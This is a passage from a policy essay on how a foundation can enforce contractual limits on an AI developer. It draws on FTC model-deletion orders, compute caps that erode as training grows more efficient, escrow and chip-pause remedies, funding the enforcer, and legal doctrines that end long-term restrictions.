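| Deadline | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Proof | Sworn statement | Sworn statement | Sworn statement, plus any confirmations from third parties |
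| Payment | None | $1.5 million | None |

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC accused it of misleading customers about this and of keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. It also gave the company 30 days to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts. For 20 years the agency could demand further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice, but no outside expert had to inspect the servers.

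The company renamed itself Paravision in September 2021. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC agreed to publish the company's one-year compliance report after the campaign group World Privacy Forum asked for a public report. The report covers the deletion in one sentence, which confirms that Paravision sent its sworn statements on time. It does not give the number of models Paravision destroyed or explain how it identified them. Paravision was still selling face recognition after the order, which it said it had trained without any of the app's data, so it may not have needed the old models by then.

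WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-management app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW collected details such as the children's weight and food intake without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. A federal court ordered WW to pay a penalty and destroy models built with the data. WW also had 30 days to destroy the data of children whose parents had not since consented, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). Disobeying the order could be contempt of court.

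The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid had used the technology to look for shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches had led staff to accuse innocent customers. The order also gave Rite Aid 60 days to identify the companies that had received its face recognition images or models, tell them to delete their copies and demand written confirmation. Government agencies with copies were exempt. Rite Aid was bankrupt, but the case could go ahead because the freeze on claims against a bankrupt company does not cover a regulator enforcing the law. The company closed its last shops in October 2025, long before the ban would have ended.

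All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that refused. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that the agency can often get remedies in a settlement that a court might not order. The FTC also had few other sanctions. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route through the courts to recover money for consumers. The agency then signalled that it would rely more on remedies such as deletion, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

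Deletion fits some breaches better than others. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a scholarly paper, notes that regulators first used it against unlawfully collected data and have since applied it more widely. At Rite Aid, the ban on using facial recognition probably protected customers more than the deletion did. Deletion would also be harsh if a general-purpose model had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the forbidden records were a millionth of its training data. A court might prefer to let the developer resume training from a copy saved before the records were used. That would remove their influence at a lower cost, provided the developer had kept the copy and an accurate training log.

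### The FTC's position in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has since become less willing to order deletion. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to review all its final orders and seek to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (DiResta 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). DiResta, who was one of Rite Aid's lawyers, finds that the agency now concentrates on false claims about AI products.

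In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, a year after making it final. That order banned a tool for writing customer reviews and did not involve deletion. But the law firm Alston & Bird explains that the agency's rules let it reopen any final order when the public interest or changed conditions justify it, so the FTC could also reopen and set aside the Everalbum order.

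In March 2026 FTC Commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that settlements with Disney and the dating site OkCupid required no deletion. But the FTC has not abandoned data deletion. Alston & Bird describes a later order that gave an education-technology company 90 days to delete some data.

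OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. Clarifai deleted the photos and the models in April 2026, after criticism of the settlement and pressure on the company from a member of Congress, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Deleting a model after up to 12 years takes away very little of what the company gained from it.

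Orders that a court has entered are harder to drop. In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay the government $400 million over children's privacy, with $100 million of that due only after a court cancelled an earlier decree against its predecessor (Ortutay, 2026, *TikTok to pay $400 million in landmark child privacy settlement*). A federal judge refused to approve the deal in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy*). If the foundation ever settles with its developer, it should ask a court to enter the settlement as a judgment.

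### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A deletion order binds the developer and people working with it, but not the thousands of strangers who may have downloaded the model. The developer cannot disable their copies, and a court would have to find each of them before it could order them to delete the model. In 2000 a federal judge in New York banned a magazine from posting DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs, but other people kept sharing the code and even printed it on T-shirts.

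Restrictions on release therefore have to work before the weights leave the developer's control. The developer could promise to give the charity 60 days' notice of any release and to get its consent first. To make the promise harder to break, it could encrypt the only complete copies so that exporting them requires two keys, one held by the charity's auditor. Notice would also give a judge time to act, and irreparable harm is easy to show because a release cannot be undone. The developer could still test demand by first offering the model on its own servers.

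### Remedies that take effect without a court

Some remedies take effect by default, so a developer that disagrees has to sue. Examples are a chip permit that the issuer does not renew, and escrow, in which a neutral agent holds money or property until a stated event. An escrow agent facing a dispute usually keeps the money until both sides or a court tell it what to do, so the contract should direct the agent to return the money to the foundation unless the auditor certifies compliance by a fixed date.

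A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the beneficiary presents certain documents. The bank checks the documents without considering the underlying dispute, and courts rarely block payment except for fraud. Shareholders can also gain voting rights after a default. The New York Stock Exchange expects listed preferred shares to let their holders elect at least two directors once a company has missed six quarterly dividends.

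Bankruptcy limits all of these remedies. American courts generally disregard clauses that end a contract because the other party has gone bankrupt. The triggers for the remedies should therefore be a breach or a missed report, either of which may happen well before that party runs out of money.

### Wrongful shut-off

Quick remedies can do harm when the enforcer is mistaken or uses them for another purpose. In 1990, during a payment dispute with the cosmetics maker Revlon, the software company Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled its warehouse software. Revlon said that two distribution centres were idle for three days. In 2014 the *New York Times* reported that lenders had equipped about two million American cars with devices that could block the ignition remotely. One mother in Las Vegas could not drive her sick daughter to hospital because her lender had disabled her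 car when she was three days late with a payment.

The foundation's developer runs medical models, so switching off all 20,000 chips could harm patients. A charity could also threaten a shut-off to win an unrelated concession. The contract should therefore let the charity pause long training runs without shutting off the chips that serve hospitals.

A short pause harms a developer much less than losing the run, because developers save copies as they train and can resume later. If replacement chips cost $2 an hour each, wrongly pausing a run on about 20,000 chips for a week would cost the developer about $6.7 million, which the foundation could set aside as compensation. An arbitrator should review every pause within a week or two, but the pause should stay in force during the review. If the foundation had to win first, the developer could finish the run before the arbitrator ruled.

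### Clauses for a breach in year 6

Assume, as before, that the forbidden model would bring in an extra $200 million and that the charity detects half of all breaches. A penalty alone would have to exceed $400 million. Taking back the chips would not come close, since after five years the original cluster might sell for a tenth of its $500 million price. The foundation should write these clauses:

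1. The foundation leases the chips for $100 million a year but lets the developer defer the rent. It forgives each year's rent five years later, unless the developer has committed a serious breach. During year 6, $500 million is therefore at stake, and the amount stays the same afterwards if the rent does.
2. The developer keeps a $100 million letter of credit in place, payable on the auditor's certificate, and gives the foundation a security interest in its other assets for the rest.
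3. If the quarterly evidence is late, training permits lapse until it arrives. After 60 days, the delay counts as a serious breach.
4. After a serious breach, the developer stops using the forbidden model and deletes it, along with any model derived from it, while the auditor watches.
5. The developer releases no weights without the charity's consent.
6. Once an arbitrator confirms a serious breach, the trust's special share elects a majority of the board for two years.

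A court is more likely to enforce the deferred rent than a $500 million fine, because the developer would be paying for chips it had used, at a modest price of about 57 cents per chip-hour. A judge could still treat the rent as a penalty, so the clause should apply only to breaches of the three conditions and to long delays in delivering evidence.

Deletion reduces what the developer gains from a breach. Suppose a developer that is caught must delete the model after earning only $50 million from it. With a one-in-two chance of detection, the expected gain from a breach falls from $200 million to $125 million, and the penalty needed to deter it falls from $400 million to $250 million. With $500 million of rent at stake, cheating would lose money on average as long as the charity caught about one breach in three.

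If the developer instead expected the forbidden model to be worth $5 billion, the deferred rent would look like a reasonable price for breaking the limit, and the developer might even borrow the money to pay it. The foundation would then have to rely on the lapsing permits, which could stop the training run before there was a model to sell.

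## Keeping a restriction in force for decades

The foundation's clauses for year 6 will work only if the 10^26 limit still rules out something that matters, the developer still depends on the foundation's chips, the charity can still pay a lawyer, and a court will still hear its case. Any of these conditions could fail over 25 years.

### How fast a compute cap ages

Training methods and data keep improving, so a model of a given ability takes less computing to train each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years a fixed cap of C operations permits a model that would have taken C × r^t operations at the start. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a threefold fall each year, the model permitted after five years would originally have taken 10^26 × 3^5, or about 2.4 × 10^28, operations. At 35% utilisation, the foundation's cluster would have needed about 110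 years to train that model at signing, but could train an equally able one in 165 days in year 5.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper that used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and compared the results with training compute. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, but the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. Much of that uncertainty comes from how much ability improves with extra compute, which could be estimated only from three families of Meta's Llama models.

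In Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and admits that the guess might change from day to day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. MIRI has proposed an international ban on training runs above a threshold, and a fast rate strengthens its case for acting soon.

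| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | What a 10^26 cap permits after five years, in operations at the starting level of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | 3× | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 7.8 × 10^29 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10^31 |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 10^32 to 8 × 10^34 |

The last two rows describe runs too large for anyone to have done at the start, so they are better read as a warning than as a forecast. MIRI's rate is higher partly because it includes post-training, the training that follows the main phase, and partly because it measures catching up, meaning how little compute a later model needs to match a level another model has already reached. A developer under a cap will usually be catching up with rivals that have no cap, so MIRI's rate may be the relevant one for the foundation, though it is based on a small number of models.

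A cap on training compute may also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger runs. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer held at 10^26 operations would miss the gains that come only with bigger runs.

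But those experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the conclusions depend on extending the trend by another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute held fixed, ability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the leading models. At those rates, the foundation's developer would keep improving a little over half as fast as the frontier.

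Epoch AI has also published a 13-fold figure for prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Prices also fall because of cheaper hardware and competition between companies, so the foundation shouldn't use this figure to adjust a limit on training. But the fall in prices makes it much cheaper to get around the 10^26 limit by letting a finished model compute for longer.

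### Fixed, indexed and reset caps

Whether a compute cap should rise or fall as it ages depends on its purpose. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants to keep anyone from building a catastrophically dangerous model, which requires lowering the threshold as methods improve. The foundation's developer, however, will ask for a higher cap as other developers' training runs grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, and compute for the biggest models has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continues, they will use roughly 3,000 times as much by 2030, and the developer will argue that a limit so far below everyone else's protects nobody. The contract should therefore state whether the cap is meant to keep the developer's models below a certain level of ability, which calls for lowering it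 over time, or to keep the developer away from the frontier, which allows raising it.

With a fixed cap, everyone knows the limit and neither side can lobby to change it. It suits a short promise, but over 25 years it will probably become either too loose to matter or unreasonably strict.

An indexed cap follows a formula, such as dividing the limit by three every year. No committee has to update it, but errors compound. If the limit should have been divided by six each year, the cap after five years is 32 times too loose, and if it should have been divided by two, the cap is more than seven times too strict. After 25 years without revision, the formula would reduce a cap of 10^26 operations to about 10^14, which one H100 can perform in about a tenth of a second.

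The European Union chose a cap of the third type, one that an official body resets, although its threshold triggers duties and does not forbid anything. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission must amend the figure "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

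The phrase "when necessary" lets a busy institution put off the decision. The foundation could do better by appointing three experts at signing and requiring them to decide every two years, with a default, such as halving the cap, if they miss the deadline. The developer would then have a strong reason to make the panel work. Either side should be able to ask an arbitrator to fill an empty seat, so that the charity can't stall to get the lower cap. The panel should need the charity's consent to raise the cap above 10^26.

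Barnett thinks a lasting cap requires restricting research that makes training more efficient and tracking new chips as they leave the few factories that make them. No private contract can do all of this. Barnett doubts that a cap without limits on research could restrain AI progress for more than a few months. The foundation can ask its own developer not to do such research, but the developer can still read what everyone else publishes.

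### Chips that wear out

Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, so a 25-year promise will outlast four or five generations of chips. If the contract restricts only "the 20,000 chips", the developer will be free of the restriction once it replaces them. The conditions should instead cover all computing that the developer and its affiliates own, rent or control.

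Replacing the chips also weakens the checks. If the new chips are four times as fast, the cluster could reach 10^26 operations in about a week in the 8-bit format, and an auditor who looks only at runs of four weeks or more would miss it. The simpler limit of 500,000 chip-days would allow four times as much computing as before. Both rules should count in H100-equivalents, using each chip's score under the export rules to convert it.

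The foundation's influence will also shrink unless it keeps paying for new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, matching the computing power of the original $500 million cluster after five years would cost about $135 million. The developer could buy a replacement at that price too, so it would have much less reason to accept an auditor in exchange for using the foundation's cluster. To remain as important to the developer, the foundation might have to spend about $500 million on each generation, or $2.5 billion over the whole term. If it can't, it should rely less on the chips in later years and more on the special share, which doesn't wear out.

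The agreement needs a separate clause to bind the developer's successors. In a merger, the surviving company normally takes on the old company's contracts, but a buyer of assets usually takes on only the obligations it agrees to. The developer should therefore promise not to sell its models, records or business unless the buyer signs the same conditions. The developer's best researchers could still leave to start their own company, which would have no obligations to the foundation. In California, where non-compete clauses are generally void, the developer could not stop them.

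### Holders that run out of money

A charity can run out of money to enforce a restriction long before it loses the right to do so. Land trusts have dealt with this problem for longer than anyone in AI. According to WeConservePA, a Pennsylvania group that publishes guides for land trusts, most of them collect one payment from the landowner when they accept an easement. They invest it, spend the returns on inspections, and usually keep the principal for enforcement. Landowners often can't afford a payment large enough for all future needs, so some trusts collect it over time, for instance by taking 20% of the price whenever the owner sells a permitted lot.

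Deferred payments carry their own risks because a promise to pay normally binds only the person who made it. In *French and Pickering v. Natale*, a Pennsylvania land trust won a judgment for more than $100,000 that it had spent enforcing an easement, but the landowner was bankrupt. The easement required the owner to repay such costs, but a federal court held that it did not work as a mortgage. Several lenders who had recorded mortgages after the easement therefore had priority over the trust, which had no claim to any of the money from the sale of the land. WeConservePA advises trusts to secure payments with a separate mortgage, which has priority from the day the trust records it.

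The foundation should therefore file a security interest for the charity's enforcement costs at signing and renew it on time. It should also pay for routine work in advance. About $52 million invested at the start, earning 3% a year after inflation, would cover an auditing team that costs $3 million a year for 25 years. A lawsuit would need a separate reserve.

Terrafirma, the land trusts' shared insurer, works because many trusts hold similar easements and few of them are in court at any one time. So far there are too few enforcers of AI restrictions to share legal costs this way, and a single case against a large developer could use up a small insurance fund.

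Many easements name a backup holder, which receives the right to enforce if the first holder dissolves or stops qualifying. Courts can also appoint a replacement, but that takes time, and the judge may not know of a suitable body. The foundation should name a second charity now, get its written consent, and send it a copy of every audit report so that it already knows the history if it has to take over. The right should also pass to the second charity if the first misses two yearly reviews or accepts money from the developer, since a charity under the developer's influence will rarely dissolve itself.

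### When the law lets go

A court may refuse to enforce a restriction for even a rich and determined holder, most simply because the holder sued too late, as Musk did with OpenAI. Delaware normally allows three years for a contract claim, but since 2014 it has let the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 agree on a period of up to 20 years. The foundation should use that option, because a developer might hide a breach for longer than three years.

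Courts may also refuse to enforce a restriction on land if the surroundings have changed so much that the restriction no longer serves its purpose. In *Trustees of Columbia College v. Thacher* (1882), New York's highest court refused to bar businesses from a house that an agreement had reserved for private residence, because an elevated railway had since transformed the street. Contract law has similar doctrines, which courts apply sparingly, especially when the parties could have foreseen the change. In year 12 the developer might argue that rivals everywhere train models thousands of times larger and that the cap now only hurts its business. The cap would be much harder to call obsolete if the expert panel had confirmed it the year before. The contract should also record that both sides expected training to become more efficient and rivals to grow.

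If the foundation makes its trust charitable, a court can revise it under the doctrine of cy pres, which lets judges redirect a charitable gift whose original purpose has become impossible or impractical. Judges differ in how readily they do this. Beryl Buck left oil shares to help people in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco, and the shares turned out to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1986 a California judge refused to let the trustee spend the money in poorer counties, even though it might have done more good there. Albert Barnes had ordered that his paintings stay exactly where he had hung them in a suburb of Philadelphia. In 2004 a judge let his foundation move them to the city because it was running out of money. An underfunded holder may therefore lose the restriction as well as the ability to enforce it.

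Finally, legal rules about duration can end a restriction early. Under the Uniform Trust Code's 21-year limit, the foundation's trust could end four years before its conditions do, unless the foundation uses Delaware law or makes the trust charitable. American courts also often let either side end a contract with no fixed term after reasonable notice, so a 25-year contract may last longer than one meant to last forever.

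### The case against binding the future

These doctrines exist partly because a permanent restriction can bind living people to the decisions of people who have died. Serkin's *Entrenching Environmentalism* examines this problem in Marlboro, a Vermont town of about 900 people, where a developer had plans for Hogback Mountain, a former ski area of nearly 600 acres. Residents raised the money to buy it in 2008 and planned to sell it to the town. The town would then give conservation easements over the land to the Vermont Land Trust and pay the trust to monitor them in perpetuity.

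American law does not let a town pass an ordinance that later voters cannot repeal. Marlboro's easements would have nearly the same effect as one, because the town could not build without the trust's agreement and the trust could not build without the town's. Serkin sees three dangers in this:

- The voters may misjudge the future, for instance if the land turns out to be ideal for a wind farm.
- A temporary majority, or a well-organised minority, may lock in its own preferences and leave outsiders to bear the cost, such as people who later can't afford a house there.
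- Later voters may simply want something else.

Serkin nevertheless thinks that such commitments are worth having. They let neighbours and buyers plan, and they protect voters who fear that a developer will later capture the town council. They also offset a bias toward development, which exists because a town can later decide to build on a protected forest but can't easily restore a forest it has built on.

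Governments can also get out of an easement by taking it through eminent domain, the power to buy property without the owner's consent. Under the usual rule, they must pay its current value. If the development rights were worth $800,000 when a town gave them up and $8 million when it wanted them back, the town would have to pay $8 million. Serkin proposes letting some governments pay the original value plus interest, which at 5% over 20 years would be about $2.1 million. This would apply where the original decision was most suspect, as in a large or fast-changing city. A small, stable town that had voted openly for the easement would still have to pay the current value, because on this view a commitment should be harder to leave the more carefully people entered it.

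Morriss (2023), in *Credible Commitments, Adaptability, & Conservation Easements*, is more critical. He argues that landowners who love their land are poor judges of which land matters for conservation, and that nobody can foresee what a changing climate will require of the land. He blames tax law, which rewards donors only for perpetual easements and makes them difficult to modify. He would borrow from the trusts that wealthy families use to share property over generations, which give someone the authority to adapt the rules while keeping the purpose.

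Part of the objection is weaker against the foundation, because its developer is a company that agreed to the conditions in return for 20,000 chips, and no town has given up its vote. A legislature could also override the contract by law, although it might have to pay compensation. The objection applies more directly to California's memorandum with OpenAI, in which one attorney general bound later ones, who cannot end it alone.

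But the conditions would still affect people who never agreed to them. In year 18, a training run above the cap might produce a much better cancer model, and the patients who needed it would have no say in the charity's decision. If the charity refuses the run, it can still permit it a year later, though patients may die during the delay. Nobody can recall a model after its release, so Serkin's point about reversibility gives a stronger case for making the ban on releasing weights hard to change.

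### Sunsets, reviews and consent

A sunset date ends a restriction automatically. It addresses much of the entrenchment objection and is easy to enforce, but the developer can prepare for it. In year 25 it could rent the extra chips and clean the data for a forbidden run, then start the run on the first day of year 26. It might also breach the conditions in the last few months, expecting nobody to find out in time. The deferred rent helps discourage a late breach, since $500 million would still be outstanding when the term ended.

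The restriction on patient records needs to last longer than the other conditions. A child whose records the hospitals shared in year 1 may live another 80 years, and the information will be sensitive for most of that time. The restriction should last as long as the developer, or anyone who got the records from the developer, keeps a copy.

Under periodic review, the restriction stays in force but someone reconsiders it on a schedule. The outcome depends largely on what happens if the reviewers do nothing. The developer can end a restriction that lapses without renewal by delaying the review, but the charity doesn't have to act if the restriction continues by default. The developer can also afford to lobby at every review, while the charity has to find the money to respond each time. Reviews therefore suit the compute cap, whose limit goes out of date, better than the weapons ban, whose purpose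 will be much the same in year 20.

A contract can let the parties change its terms at any time, but only with the charity's consent. Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, could drop their AGI clause in April 2026 without any outsider's agreement. The charity might refuse unreasonably, or sell its consent for a large donation. The contract should forbid it to take anything of value for agreeing, and require it to publish its reasons a month before any change takes effect, so that the backup holder and the attorney general have time to object. The developer should be able to appeal a refusal to an arbitrator, who could overrule the charity only if the condition no longer served its stated purpose, and not merely because it lowered the developer's profit.
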